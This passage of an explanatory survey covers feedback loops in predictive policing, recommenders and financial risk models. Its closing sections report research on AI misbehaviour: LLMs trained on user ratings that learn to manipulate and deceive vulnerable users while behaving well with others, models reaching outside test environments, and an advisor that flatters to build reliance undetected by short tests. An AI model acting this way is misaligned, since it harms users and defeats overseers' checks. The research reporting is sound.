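The department can correct for this by discarding a share of each area's discovered crimes equal to that area's share of patrols. Suppose the officer spends 900 of 1,000 days in B, where the crime rate is 11%, and the other 100 in A, where it is 10%. The officer discovers 99 crimes in B and 10 in A, so B accounts for 91% of the discoveries. The department then discards 90% of the discoveries from B and 10% of those from A. On average this leaves 9.9 crimes in B and 9 in A, a ratio of 11 to 10, which matches the true rates.

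Dividing each count by the area's share of patrols has the same effect without discarding any data. Here it gives 99/0.9 = 110 and 10/0.1 = 100. Survey statisticians use this method when some people are more likely than others to be sampled.

The correction works because the department knows how often it sent officers to each area, just as engineers could reweight records of a car's fast and slow passes because they knew its policy. It also requires some patrols in both areas, because if officers never patrol A, there are no discoveries from A to reweight.

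A department can apply the repair by filtering the records that go into PredPol, without changing the software. In simulation, the predictions then fluctuated around the right share, though they remained noisy.

Using crimes that residents report reduces the error even without this repair, because reports come from both areas wherever the officer goes. Suppose reports and discoveries carry equal weight and the crime rates are again 10% and 11%. Ensign and colleagues' formula then gives B 53.6% of the patrols, close to the right share of 52.4%. With those patrols, B supplies 52.4% of the reports and 56.0% of the discoveries, which together make up 53.6% of all records. The patrol plan is performatively stable, since the data it produces lead back to the same plan, but it still sends slightly too many patrols to B.

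For the two Oakland areas, the same formula gives about 60% instead of 56.7%. To remove the rest of the error, the department has to ignore or correct discoveries. Ensign and colleagues discard only discoveries and give full weight to reports from the area the officer did not visit.

### When residents report unequally

These results assume that reports and discoveries are proportional to crime. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that this is often untrue and that their repair may fail when it is.

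Vendors object that the urn model describes the wrong kind of data. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) cites PredPol's statement that it uses no data on drug offenses or arrests. The makers of HunchLab, a similar product, say that it relies on victims' reports of property and violent crime. The objection is fair when applied to the Oakland simulations, which concern drug crime. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), around 80% of crime reports come from victims or witnesses and about 6% from police on the scene.

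But victims' reports can mislead a model even without a feedback loop. Suppose one district has 100 robberies and victims report 20% of them, while another has 60 and victims report 50%. The police then have 20 records from the first district and 30 from the second, so they send more patrols to the district with fewer robberies.

Akpinar and colleagues simulated this for Bogotá, using a survey of about 10,000 residents in 19 districts. They generated crimes at each district's victimization rate, removed those that victims would not have reported, and fitted a model like PredPol's to the rest. The predicted hot spots moved away from districts with high crime and low reporting. The crimes were generated with a model similar to the fitted one, so the error came mainly from the reporting and not from a badly chosen model.

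Discarding discoveries in proportion to patrols can't fix this, because it corrects only for where officers went. A department would also need to know each area's reporting rate, but the main US victim survey publishes rates only for the whole country and for urban, suburban and rural areas. It is also hard to guess which neighborhoods report less. Akpinar and colleagues cite US research in which reporting rates differed between poorer neighborhoods and others for simple assaults, but not for robberies or aggravated assaults.

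*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) looks for areas where crime reporting differs from that in otherwise similar areas. Auditors can use these differences to decide where to look, but as the paper cautions, a difference is not an estimate of missing crime.

### Field trials of predictive policing

Brantingham, Mohler and colleagues (2018) tested a version of the PredPol model in a randomized trial in Los Angeles. The model chose the places to patrol on some days, and human analysts chose them on others. The researchers found no significant difference between the two in the arrest rates of racial and ethnic groups. Police made more arrests at the places the model chose, but not after adjusting for the amount of crime there.

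This evidence comes from real patrols, but it does not test the loop. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, point out that the trial did not examine how patrols concentrate after long use. The comparison group is also a problem, because if the analysts relied on the same distorted records, both methods could be biased in the same way and the trial would find no difference.

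Other trials cast doubt on the urn model's assumption that patrols record crime but do not prevent it. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) tested patrols in Pittsburgh, using predictions of crimes whose reporting depends relatively little on police presence. According to Akpinar and colleagues, serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and by 24% in chronic ones, and 20,000 patrols led to only four arrests. With so few arrests, the feedback loop created by crimes that police discover would have been very weak.

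If patrols deter crime, the records can also mislead in the opposite direction. A department might see crime fall in an area, conclude that the area had become safe, and move its patrols elsewhere, only for crime to return. But deterrence is not certain. A randomized trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence that crime fell.

### Baltimore

Semsar and colleagues used crime records from Baltimore to simulate 300 days of patrols. They compared PredPol with hot-spot policing, in which a department sends officers where past crimes were most concentrated. Each simulated officer had a 50% chance of detecting any crime in the neighborhood they patrolled. Eight scenarios varied the number of officers, the types of crime and whether residents also reported 40% of crimes.

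Patrols became concentrated under both PredPol and hot-spot policing. PredPol had the highest average detection rate in seven of the eight scenarios, and the smallest gap between Black and White neighborhoods in five or six, depending on the measure. But its patrols became less equal across neighborhoods in all eight scenarios, compared with six for hot-spot policing based on the past month and three for a version that used a longer history. PredPol's advantage might therefore disappear over a longer period.

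The direction of the bias also differed from Oakland, where Lum and Isaac had found that PredPol would concentrate patrols in minority neighborhoods. In Baltimore, PredPol's patrols shifted over time toward White neighborhoods in most scenarios when it used records of all crimes, but toward Black neighborhoods when it used only records of aggravated assault. Black neighborhoods still received more police on average in most of the simulations.

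The simulation treats recorded crimes as all the crimes that occurred, gives every neighborhood the same reporting rate, and leaves out deterrence. It can show that the direction of the bias depends on the data, but it is weaker evidence about which Baltimore neighborhoods would get too many patrols.

### How recommendations affect interests and records

A recommender can change both what people like and what the platform learns about their tastes. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) studies the effect on what people like. In the simulation, a person with interest μ in an item clicks it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). For items that reinforce interest, μ rises by a small amount δ after a click and falls by δ if the person ignores the item.

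At μ = 0, the person clicks half the time, and interest doesn't tend to rise or fall. At μ = 1, the person clicks 73% of the time, so interest rises by an average of 0.46δ per showing. At μ = −1, it falls by the same amount on average. Small likes and dislikes therefore tend to grow. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, interest in an item moves arbitrarily far from its starting point if the recommender never stops showing the item.

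The study compared five recommenders that each showed 5 items at a time from a pool of 100. All but the one that chose at random quickly narrowed both their recommendations and the person's strongest interests to about five items. A recommender given the person's exact current interests did this faster than two standard algorithms that had to estimate them by trial and error, so more accurate prediction made the narrowing faster.

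Jiang and colleagues recommend continual random exploration and a steadily growing pool of items, so that the recommender does not have to keep showing the same ones. If the pool is fixed, random exploration only slows the process.

All this depends on interest reinforcing itself. In a simpler version of the model, interest returns to a steady level if people gradually tire of what they see. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that interests are not directly observable, so their theory and simulations can't show which case is more common.

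*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) holds people's preferences fixed, which isolates the effect on the platform's data. Its simulated users score each item by multiplying what they know of its value by n^(−0.8), where n is its place in the list. An item worth 0.5 in first place then beats an item worth 0.8 in second place, which scores 0.46. The platform records a choice of the first item, although the user would have preferred the second.

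When the platform retrained on such records, its users behaved more and more alike without getting more value from their choices. The users who got the least value had also become the most like others. Chaney and colleagues add that tests on recorded choices favor recommenders similar to the one that produced the records. A platform that tests on its old recommender's records may therefore reject a better one.

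### A sleep reminder that raised late-night use

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms. For about a week in spring 2022, the platform promoted short videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late and time to sleep. It randomly assigned 10% of its users to the campaign. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the recommender ranked these videos higher for each of those users until one appeared in their feed.

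The researchers analyzed 100,000 users from each group. Late-night use was 14.75% higher in the campaign group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18% higher. Only 18% of the campaign group and 2% of the control group received a reminder, so these averages include many people who did not. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign, while the effect on total use faded after about six weeks.

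Luo and colleagues attribute this to "forced exploration". The recommender had rarely shown celebrity videos to some people who would have enjoyed them, so it had little data on their interest. The campaign produced that data, and the recommender then showed these people more of what they liked. The campaign had no detectable effect on the people who did not open the app at night.

The researchers also considered other explanations:

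| Explanation | What it predicts | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| The videos persuaded people to stay up, or were a novelty | An effect that fades after the campaign or stays with the reminder videos | Late-night use stayed higher for eight weeks |
| The videos briefly drew attention to the app | No lasting change in unrelated categories | The mix of recommendations changed across many categories |
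| The videos advertised celebrity content | People become more willing to watch celebrity-related recommendations in particular | People watched a larger share of recommendations in almost all categories |
| People formed a habit | More of what they already watched | The mix of videos changed |
| People became more attached to the app | More viewing of live streams too | No detectable change in live-stream viewing |

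The recommender did favor categories related to celebrity content, consistent with the explanation, but the changes were small. Games gained the most, rising from 3.9% to about 4.1% of recommendations. Luo and colleagues think the recommender also got better at choosing videos within each category, which would explain why people watched more of what it offered.

They also expected the largest effect on people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant. The researchers also could not fully rule out a stronger attachment to the app as an explanation. People who stay up later may also watch different things at night, which would change the mix of videos even if the recommender stayed the same.

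The platform assigned people at random, so the rise in use is well established, but the explanation is less certain. Whatever the explanation, a platform that had promised to reduce late-night use and took this measure to do so would have broken its promise as a result.

### Individual variety and total demand

A recommender can increase the variety of products each person buys while reducing the variety sold overall. Suppose 100 people each buy a different product. If a recommender leads all of them to buy the same five products instead, each person buys a wider range, but the number of different products sold falls from 100 to five.

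Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, simulated two years of shopping, starting from the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers. As they raised the share of purchases based on recommendations from 0 to 100%, individual customers' purchases became more evenly spread across products, but total demand became more concentrated under most of the recommenders. With one recommender, the average overlap between two customers' purchases more than doubled. With the most accurate one, at full adoption, total demand was about as concentrated as it was without recommendations, and the overlap fell by a third.

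A follow-up simulation changes how to read the result for individuals. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, again found that individual variety was greater with high adoption than with low adoption at the end of the two years, most clearly in data from the music service Last.fm. But when they held adoption fixed and followed people over time, individual variety fell under every recommender. Total demand became much more concentrated in the Amazon data, but only slightly more in the Last.fm data.

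Individual variety fell at every adoption rate, including zero, where nobody follows a recommendation. At least part of the fall must therefore come from how the simulated people choose on their own, because 40% of the items they consider are ones they have often chosen before. To measure how much recommenders add to the fall for real people, a platform would have to withhold recommendations from a random group and follow everyone for months, as Luo and colleagues followed people with and without the sleep reminder.

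## Financial risk models that changed the markets they measured

When one firm sells assets, it changes the market prices that other firms use to estimate their risk. A risk model can therefore be accurate when one small firm uses it but wrong when many firms do.

### Value-at-risk and the selling spiral

Banks and funds often measure their risk by value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely. If a fund has a one-day 99% VaR of $5 million, it should lose more than $5 million on only one day in 100. Suppose daily returns follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation σ, which traders call volatility. Losses then exceed 2.33σ on one day in 100, so a holding worth H has

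VaR = 2.33 × σ × H

A fund with capital K that wants to keep its VaR within that capital can hold a position of at most K/(2.33σ), where σ is the position's daily volatility. With capital of $5 million and volatility of 2%, the limit is 5/(2.33 × 0.02) ≈ $107 million. This limit guarantees that the fund will lose its entire capital on at most one day in 100, provided that future returns vary as much as past ones did and the fund's own trades do not move the price.

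As an illustration, suppose volatility rises to 3% and each million dollars sold lowers the price by 0.02%. The limit falls to $72 million, so the fund sells about $36 million and the price falls by 0.7%. The fund loses about $0.8 million on its original holding, which cuts its capital to $4.2 million and its limit to $61 million. It then has to sell another $11 million, which lowers its capital to $4.1 million and its limit to $58 million. A third sale of about $2 million nearly ends the process, after the fund has lost almost a fifth of its capital through its own selling.

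If five such funds use the same rule, they first sell $179 million in total, and the price falls by 3.6%. Each fund's capital drops to about $1.2 million and its limit to $17 million, so each has to sell $55 million more. These sales lower the price by another 5.5% and cost each fund $3.9 million, over three times its remaining capital.

With one fund, the second sale is 0.31 times the first, and the sales die out. With five funds, the second sale is 1.5 times the first. The example leaves out buyers attracted by the lower price, who would slow the spiral. It also holds volatility at 3%, but price falls this large would raise it and make the funds sell even more.

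The funds don't have to be large. A fund with a hundredth of the capital would sell $0.36 million and lower the price by only 0.007%, so the assumption that its own trades don't matter would be nearly true. But 500 such funds would sell as much as the five large ones, and all 500 would fail.

### Endogenous risk

In *Endogenous Risk*, Danielsson and Shin (2002) call risk endogenous when it comes from shocks that the system itself generates or amplifies. This happens when people react to events and their reactions affect what happens next. Ordinary risk models treat the market like a roulette wheel, whose outcomes do not depend on the bets. Danielsson and Shin argue that in a crisis the market is more like poker, because the outcome depends on how the players respond to each other.

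Their main example is the Millennium Bridge in London, which swayed violently on its opening day in June 2000. Each walker pushes slightly sideways with every step, and these pushes normally cancel out. But when the bridge moved, everyone adjusted their stance at the same moment, which moved it further. In later tests, the movement grew only slightly as more people came onto the bridge, up to a critical number of 156. With ten more people it grew sharply, so a test with 100 walkers would not have revealed the problem.

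In *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (2010), Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand argue that market risk settles where the risk that traders perceive equals the risk that their actions produce. A performatively stable prediction model is self-consistent in the same way. Suppose that when traders believe volatility is p, their trading makes actual volatility 1% + 0.5p. A belief in 2% then produces 2%, so the data match the belief. If traders borrow more and the 0.5 rises to 0.8, the self-confirming level becomes 5%. A model fitted to the earlier data would have matched them perfectly but would not have predicted this increase.

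MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity*, a work in the sociology of finance, uses its title word for a related problem, in which using a model undermines the model's own postulates. Showing this takes more than showing that the model was wrong. One has to name an assumption that failed and show that using the model helped make it fail.

### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

In the 1980s, many pension funds adopted portfolio insurance, a trading strategy meant to limit their losses if stocks fell. The strategy imitates a put option, a right to sell at a fixed price, which gains value when the market falls. Suppose an option on a stock portfolio would gain 30 cents for each dollar the portfolio lost. A fund can get almost the same protection by keeping 70% of its money in stocks and 30% in cash. Once the market falls, the option would gain more for each further dollar lost, perhaps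 50 cents, so the fund must cut its stocks to 50%. The strategy therefore requires selling as prices fall, and it assumes the fund can sell at close to the current price.

The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which Nicholas Brady chaired, estimated that such programs covered $60 billion to $90 billion of stocks by October 1987. The amount had more than quadrupled during the year. Pension funds that adopted the strategy typically bought more stocks because they expected to be able to sell quickly, and this helped push prices up before the crash.

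From Wednesday 14 October to Friday 16 October, the market fell by about 10%. A typical program required a fund to sell more than 20% of its stocks after such a fall, which meant at least $12 billion of sales across all the programs. Portfolio insurers had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders could see that more sales were coming, so they sold first and hoped to buy back at lower prices.

On Monday 19 October, the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6%. Portfolio insurers sold about $4 billion in index futures, which are contracts on the value of a whole group of stocks. These sales made up over 40% of the day's futures trading, excluding trades by professional market makers. Three insurers also sold almost $2 billion of stocks directly. Yet portfolio insurers made only a small fraction of the sales their formulas required. Futures on the S&P 500 index fell by 29%, more than the stocks themselves,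 so selling futures, the usual way of carrying out the strategy, had become very expensive.

The task force wrote of an "illusion of liquidity", meaning that investors had counted on far more buyers than the market could supply. One of its members makes the same point in Stories.Finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, which blames the vendors for selling the idea to too many investors. The assumption that funds could sell without moving the price much failed, partly because of the funds' own selling.

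Investigators disagreed about how much of the crash this explains. The task force itself found that the fall began with news of a trade deficit $1.5 billion larger than expected and a bill to end tax benefits for corporate takeovers. Stocks were also expensive by historical standards. The US futures regulator, the CFTC (1988), argued that the spiral theory describes at most a brief adjustment between futures and stock prices, and that a change in the overall price level causes this adjustment, not the reverse. GAO's *Financial Markets* (1988), a report by Congress's auditors, attributed the crash to a mix of macroeconomic, political, psychological and trading factors.

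The insurers' sales of about $6 billion were roughly 15% of the $41 billion of stocks and futures traded that Monday on the main New York and Chicago exchanges. They could have caused a larger share of the price fall, because others also sold in expectation of them. On the other hand, the London market was already down 10% by midday, before New York opened. A storm had closed it on Friday, so part of that fall was probably a delayed response to the previous week.

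The records are good evidence that the formulas produced large sales because prices had fallen, and that the strategy became hard to carry out when funds most needed it. They can't show how far prices would have fallen without the strategy. The task force recommended coordinated trading halts, among other measures. A halt gives buyers time to arrive, but it also prevents insured funds from making the sales their strategy relies on.

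### Long-Term Capital Management in 1998

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund that bet mainly on small price differences between similar assets. For example, such a fund buys older Treasury bonds, which have a slightly higher yield, and bets against newer ones, which are easier to sell. It profits if the gap in yields narrows. Because each gap is small, the fund must borrow heavily to earn much from it.

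The figures come from the President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999). LTCM earned about 40% a year in 1995 and 1996. At the end of 1997 it returned $2.7 billion to its investors but apparently kept its positions as large as before. This left $4.8 billion of capital to support assets that exceeded $125 billion the following August. A 4% fall in the value of those assets would have wiped out the capital.

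On 17 August 1998, Russia devalued the ruble and suspended payments on some of its debt. Investors around the world moved into safe assets that were easy to sell, and the gaps that LTCM had bet would narrow all widened together. The fund lost $1.8 billion that month, which left it with $2.3 billion in capital and assets worth over 50 times that. It could not close its positions quickly because they were too large, in a few cases well over 10% of all outstanding contracts in a futures market. On 23 September, fourteen firms agreed to rescue the fund by investing about $3.6 billion for a 90% stake.

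LTCM's models assumed that its bets in different markets were largely independent, and that it could reduce them without large losses. The fund's success helped undermine both assumptions. Danielsson and Shin describe how other hedge funds and the trading desks of investment banks copied its strategy. The price gaps they were betting on narrowed, so the firms borrowed more to keep earning the same profits. When some firms sold, the others suffered losses on the same positions, and those with the most debt had to sell too. Markets with little else in common then fell together because the same firms had invested in all of them.

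Danielsson and Shin add that when traders have borrowed this much, the price is likely either to hold or to fall a long way. In October 1998, as traders abandoned another popular bet financed with borrowed yen, the dollar fell from 131 to 112 yen in two days. A bell curve fitted to calm months assigns almost no probability to such moves.

The President's Working Group on Financial Markets agreed that LTCM's models had underestimated the effect of its own positions. But it put more emphasis on leverage, the use of borrowed money, and on how investors and lenders had failed to limit it. *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a GAO report, also blamed weak credit checks by banks and brokers. This explanation is compatible with the spiral, because debt determines the spiral's strength. In the earlier example, a fund that held only half its limit, or $54 million, would not have had to sell anything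 when volatility rose to 3%.

### Credit models before 2008

The credit models used before 2008 depended on an assumption about how often borrowers default together. Banks pooled mortgages and sold claims on the pool in slices. The safest slice lost money only after defaults had wiped out all the others, and rating agencies relied on models to decide how safe it was.

Suppose a pool contains 100 mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default, and the safest slice loses money only if more than 15 default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is about 1 in 27,000. Now suppose the chance of default is 3% when house prices rise, which happens nine times out of ten, and 23% when they fall. The average is still 5%, but the safest slice now loses money about one time in ten. Data from years of rising prices would reveal little about defaults when prices fall.

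Widespread use of the models probably made defaults more likely to coincide. High ratings made mortgages easy to finance, so lenders made more of them, including to people with weaker finances, and the extra lending pushed up house prices. Many borrowers could keep up their payments only by refinancing, which required prices to stay high. When prices fell, these borrowers could no longer refinance, and many defaulted at around the same time.

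But the models are only part of the explanation. Lenders who planned to sell their mortgages had little reason to check borrowers' incomes, and the companies that issued the securities paid the agencies that rated them. These incentives would have led to bad loans and generous ratings even with a better model. The case for counterperformativity is therefore weaker here than in 1987, when the formulas required the sales.

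The selling that followed is closer to the earlier episodes. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand describe in *Modelling financial turmoil through endogenous risk* how firms cut their exposure when measured risk rises, which harms other firms and leads them to cut theirs too. They call the crisis of 2007–9 a "live laboratory" for such episodes.

### Many firms with similar AI models

If many firms rely on the same AI model, or on models trained on the same data, they may react to news in the same way without copying one another. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators, addressed this in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). According to Sharecafe's *Global Regulators Increase Scrutiny of AI Risks*, the FSB warned that dependence on the same models and specialized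 hardware could lead to herd-like behavior. The trade publication A-Team Insight reports that the FSB advised supervisors to watch for reliance on common data or pre-trained models.

There is little evidence that this is already happening. Oezcan (2025), a member of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) secretariat, told a seminar in Helsinki that the increased use of AI was "not yet transformational". The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from June, again lists market correlations among four AI-related vulnerabilities that could threaten financial stability. It finds little evidence of generative AI trading fully autonomously, but notes that firms are exploring AI agents that scan the news, generate trading signals and prepare orders. The FSB published the final version in October, according to a notice from the Bank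 of Japan (2026).

These documents warn of a risk but report no case in which AI systems moved a market together. This absence is only weak reassurance. Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) quotes the FSB as saying that market correlations are among the vulnerabilities "particularly difficult to monitor", partly because data are limited.

The crash of 1987 suggests that supervisors would need to compare how much trading programs would sell after a price fall with how much buyers would take at close to the current price. Programs in 1987 covered at least $60 billion of stocks, and a 10% fall required them to sell 20%, so anyone who knew those figures could have calculated the $12 billion of sales in advance. A list of which firms use which AI model would not give supervisors this comparison, because two firms with the same model may trade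 differently if their capital and clients differ, and two separately built models may have learned to sell on the same signal.

Supervisors have no simple formula for calculating how much a trading system that learned its behavior from data will sell, but they could have firms run their systems on the same simulated market fall and add up the sales. They would then have to lower the simulated price to reflect those sales and have the firms run the systems again, because the first round shows only the response to the original shock. Danielsson and Shin likewise argue that stress tests in general should not assume that other firms will not react. The result would still depend on an estimate of how far each sale moves the price, and that estimate is least reliable in a crash, when buyers may withdraw.

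If the simulated sales are too large, supervisors can require firms to hold more capital before a crash. They can also relax the rules during one. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, British authorities suspended for several weeks a test that required life insurers to show they could survive a further 25% fall in the market. In the earlier example, letting each fund keep its $107 million when volatility rises to 3% would prevent the forced sales. But the chance that a fund loses all its capital in a day would rise from 1% to about 6%, even if nobody sells.

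## Systems that gain from changing their own conditions

Some systems score better on the measure their designers chose when conditions move in a particular direction, unlike the pension funds of 1987, which gained nothing from the price falls that their own sales helped to cause. A news recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by learning what its readers like or by driving away readers whose tastes are hard to predict.

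*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in a system's inputs that its own behavior causes. Such a shift may be a welcome side effect, as when a collision warning system prevents crashes and so changes the data it later receives.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish the shift from the incentive to cause it. A system has this incentive if causing the shift would improve its score. The incentive is revealed if the training method would lead the system to act on it, and hidden otherwise. The news recommender has an incentive to drive readers away whenever some readers are easier to predict than others. The incentive stays hidden if training ignores how today's recommendations affect who reads tomorrow.

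This suggests an obvious remedy, which is to train systems only on immediate results.

### Does short-sighted training remove the incentive?

Krueger and colleagues tested the remedy with a game in which an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The table shows the agent's reward in each round.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
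| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more now but reduces the next round's reward by 1. A short-sighted agent should therefore defect every time. If it cooperates, it is giving up immediate reward for better conditions later, which its training was meant to rule out.

Simple short-sighted algorithms passed this test. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Large populations often learned to cooperate, although each agent still learned only from immediate rewards. Agents that happened to cooperate had better conditions in the next round, so they scored well and the procedure copied them.

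Cooperation also appeared without any selection between agents. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how much reward each action brings, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, even though future rewards were given no weight. To see how, suppose an agent repeats its previous move nine times out of ten. Its cooperative moves mostly follow cooperation, so they earn 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1 on average. Its defections mostly follow defection and earn 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.4. Cooperating looks better because these averages mix the effect of a move with the conditions in which the agent usually makes it.

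Krueger and colleagues tried rotating agents among copies of the environment, so that an agent that improves its conditions leaves the benefit to another. This nearly eliminated cooperation in most versions of the game, but it did not work in a simulated news recommender. There, population-based training made predictions more accurate but also made readers' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so a trial of a weak early version could miss the problem.

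A company can create similar selection by accident. If it tries several short-sighted recommenders for a month and keeps the one with the most clicks at the end, it favors recommenders that made users easier to please. To prevent this, the whole process of choosing a system would have to be short-sighted, including the decisions of the people who run it.

### Recommenders that shift preferences

Even a consistently short-sighted recommender can change what people like, as the earlier simulations of narrowing interests showed. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared this side effect with the changes that occur when a recommender has an incentive to cause them.

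Each simulated user's preference is a direction on a circle, starting near 130°. Users gradually adopt preferences that the content they expect to see will satisfy. Users with preferences near 80° and 270° choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. One recommender maximized immediate engagement, and another used reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over the whole interaction.

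The researchers also trained a long-run recommender with a penalty for shifting preferences. It had to choose items that users would value under three sets of preferences: their current ones, their initial ones, and those they would have developed if they had seen random recommendations. The table shows how each recommender's choices scored.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
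|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but the items it recommended had slightly negative value under users' original preferences. The short-sighted recommender shifted users' preferences in the same direction, but by less. The penalty reduced the long-run recommender's engagement by 30% and kept users' preferences much closer to both sets of comparison preferences.

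Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a long-run recommender would act on its incentive, and the penalized one did well, as expected, on scores it was trained to raise. They then ran a harder test, in which designers don't know how preferences change. They trained a model of the users on recorded choices and used it to train new recommenders. The sum of the three scores was 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it.

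The learned model was less reliable for evaluating recommenders. It estimated a total of 8.91 for the unpenalized long-run recommender in the table, but the true total was 6.33. It still ranked both penalized recommenders above both unpenalized ones, but it reversed the order of the two penalized ones. Designers could therefore rely on it to decide whether to use the penalty, but not to choose between similar recommenders. To guarantee that a shift stays within a limit, they would also need to know how far the model can underestimate the shift.

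### Language models trained on user feedback

Chatbot developers can train a language model on the ratings its users give, such as a thumbs up. The model can then score better by influencing the people who rate it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports that models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

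This makes the behavior hard to find. An auditor who reads the conversations of 50 randomly chosen users has a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable users. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows what this kind of training can produce, but not how common the result is among real chatbots.

More recent work considers slower changes. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favors personalization but warns that personalized models might gradually shift users' preferences in commercially or politically valuable directions. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) examines a feedback loop between users' politics and the models that learn from those users.

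### An advisor that builds reliance

An old proposal for making AI safe is to confine a system so that it can only answer questions. The proposal assumes that the confinement holds. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the company's models had reached outside systems during tests, days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had left a test environment assumed to be closed. In Anthropic's case, the assumption was false from the start because, according to IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*, the models had internet access by mistake.

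Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, asks what can go wrong even if the confinement holds. Let ε be a person's reliance, meaning the share of their behavior that follows the advice. After each round it becomes

ε′ = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

where δ is the rate at which reliance fades and η is how strongly the latest message builds it. Suppose δ = 0.05, η = 0.15 and the person starts with a reliance of 0.10. After one round it is 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.23, and after two it is about 0.33. It approaches η/(η + δ) = 0.75. If engineers certify at deployment that reliance is below 0.25, the certificate is correct that day and still correct after one round, but wrong after two.

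Whether an advisor gains from building reliance depends on how long the relationship lasts. In Oberman's model, the advisor's reward is the user's approval, which rises with reliance because users who rarely question an answer rate it more highly. The advisor can give the most helpful answer or a more flattering one that builds reliance.

In the paper's own example, a flattering message costs 0.1 in approval now and closes 1% of the gap between current and full reliance. Approval rises by the same amount as reliance, nothing fades, and each round counts 95% as much as the one before. If the advisor flatters in the first round of a 15-round session, the other 14 rounds repay

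0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) ≈ 0.097

which is less than the cost of 0.1. A 16th round raises the repayment to 0.102. The advisor that maximizes approval therefore never builds reliance in 15-round sessions, but does in 16-round ones.

At 16 rounds, only the first message is worth sending, and it raises reliance to just 1%. If the relationship has no fixed end, the best policy is to flatter for 64 rounds, until reliance reaches about 47%.

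Engineers who test the advisor in 15-round sessions would find nothing wrong, even if it will later serve people for years. Checking each message separately doesn't help either, because a message can build reliance while recommending exactly what the person would have done anyway. Oberman proves that any useful limit on the eventual loss must account for how long the relationship will matter to the advisor, not only for reliance at deployment.

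One safeguard is an external cap that holds reliance below a fixed level whatever the advisor sends, for example through a rule that people make three quarters of their decisions without it. In Oberman's example, a cap of 0.25 limits the loss in each round to a quarter of what the person could achieve alone. But the advisor can still gain by raising reliance up to the cap, and the cap does not undo past harm. If an advisor tells someone every month to sell their house, and each time there is a 25% chance that they follow the advice, the chance that they still own it after ten months is about 6%.

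The other safeguard, a memory reset, regularly returns reliance to zero. In the example, a reset every 15 rounds removes the incentive to flatter because the gains from flattery never make up for its losses before the next reset. But it does not limit how far reliance can rise between resets. If each message closed 15% of the gap instead of 1%, 14 messages would bring reliance to about 90%. A reset can't get the house back either, and neither safeguard restores skills that people lose when they stop using them.

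The reset in the model also erases the person's reliance on the chatbot. Deleting a real chatbot's memory may not do this, because someone who has come to trust it may go on trusting it. If reliance instead faded by 5% a round, it would take about 14 rounds without flattery to halve.

Oberman calls the reliance formula a caricature, and nobody has measured its parameters in real users. The model also leaves out people who use advice to form their own plans. The 15-round figure is therefore no guide to how long a real session should be, but the example shows why a guarantee's assumptions should include the length of use.

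### Choosing among self-fulfilling forecasts

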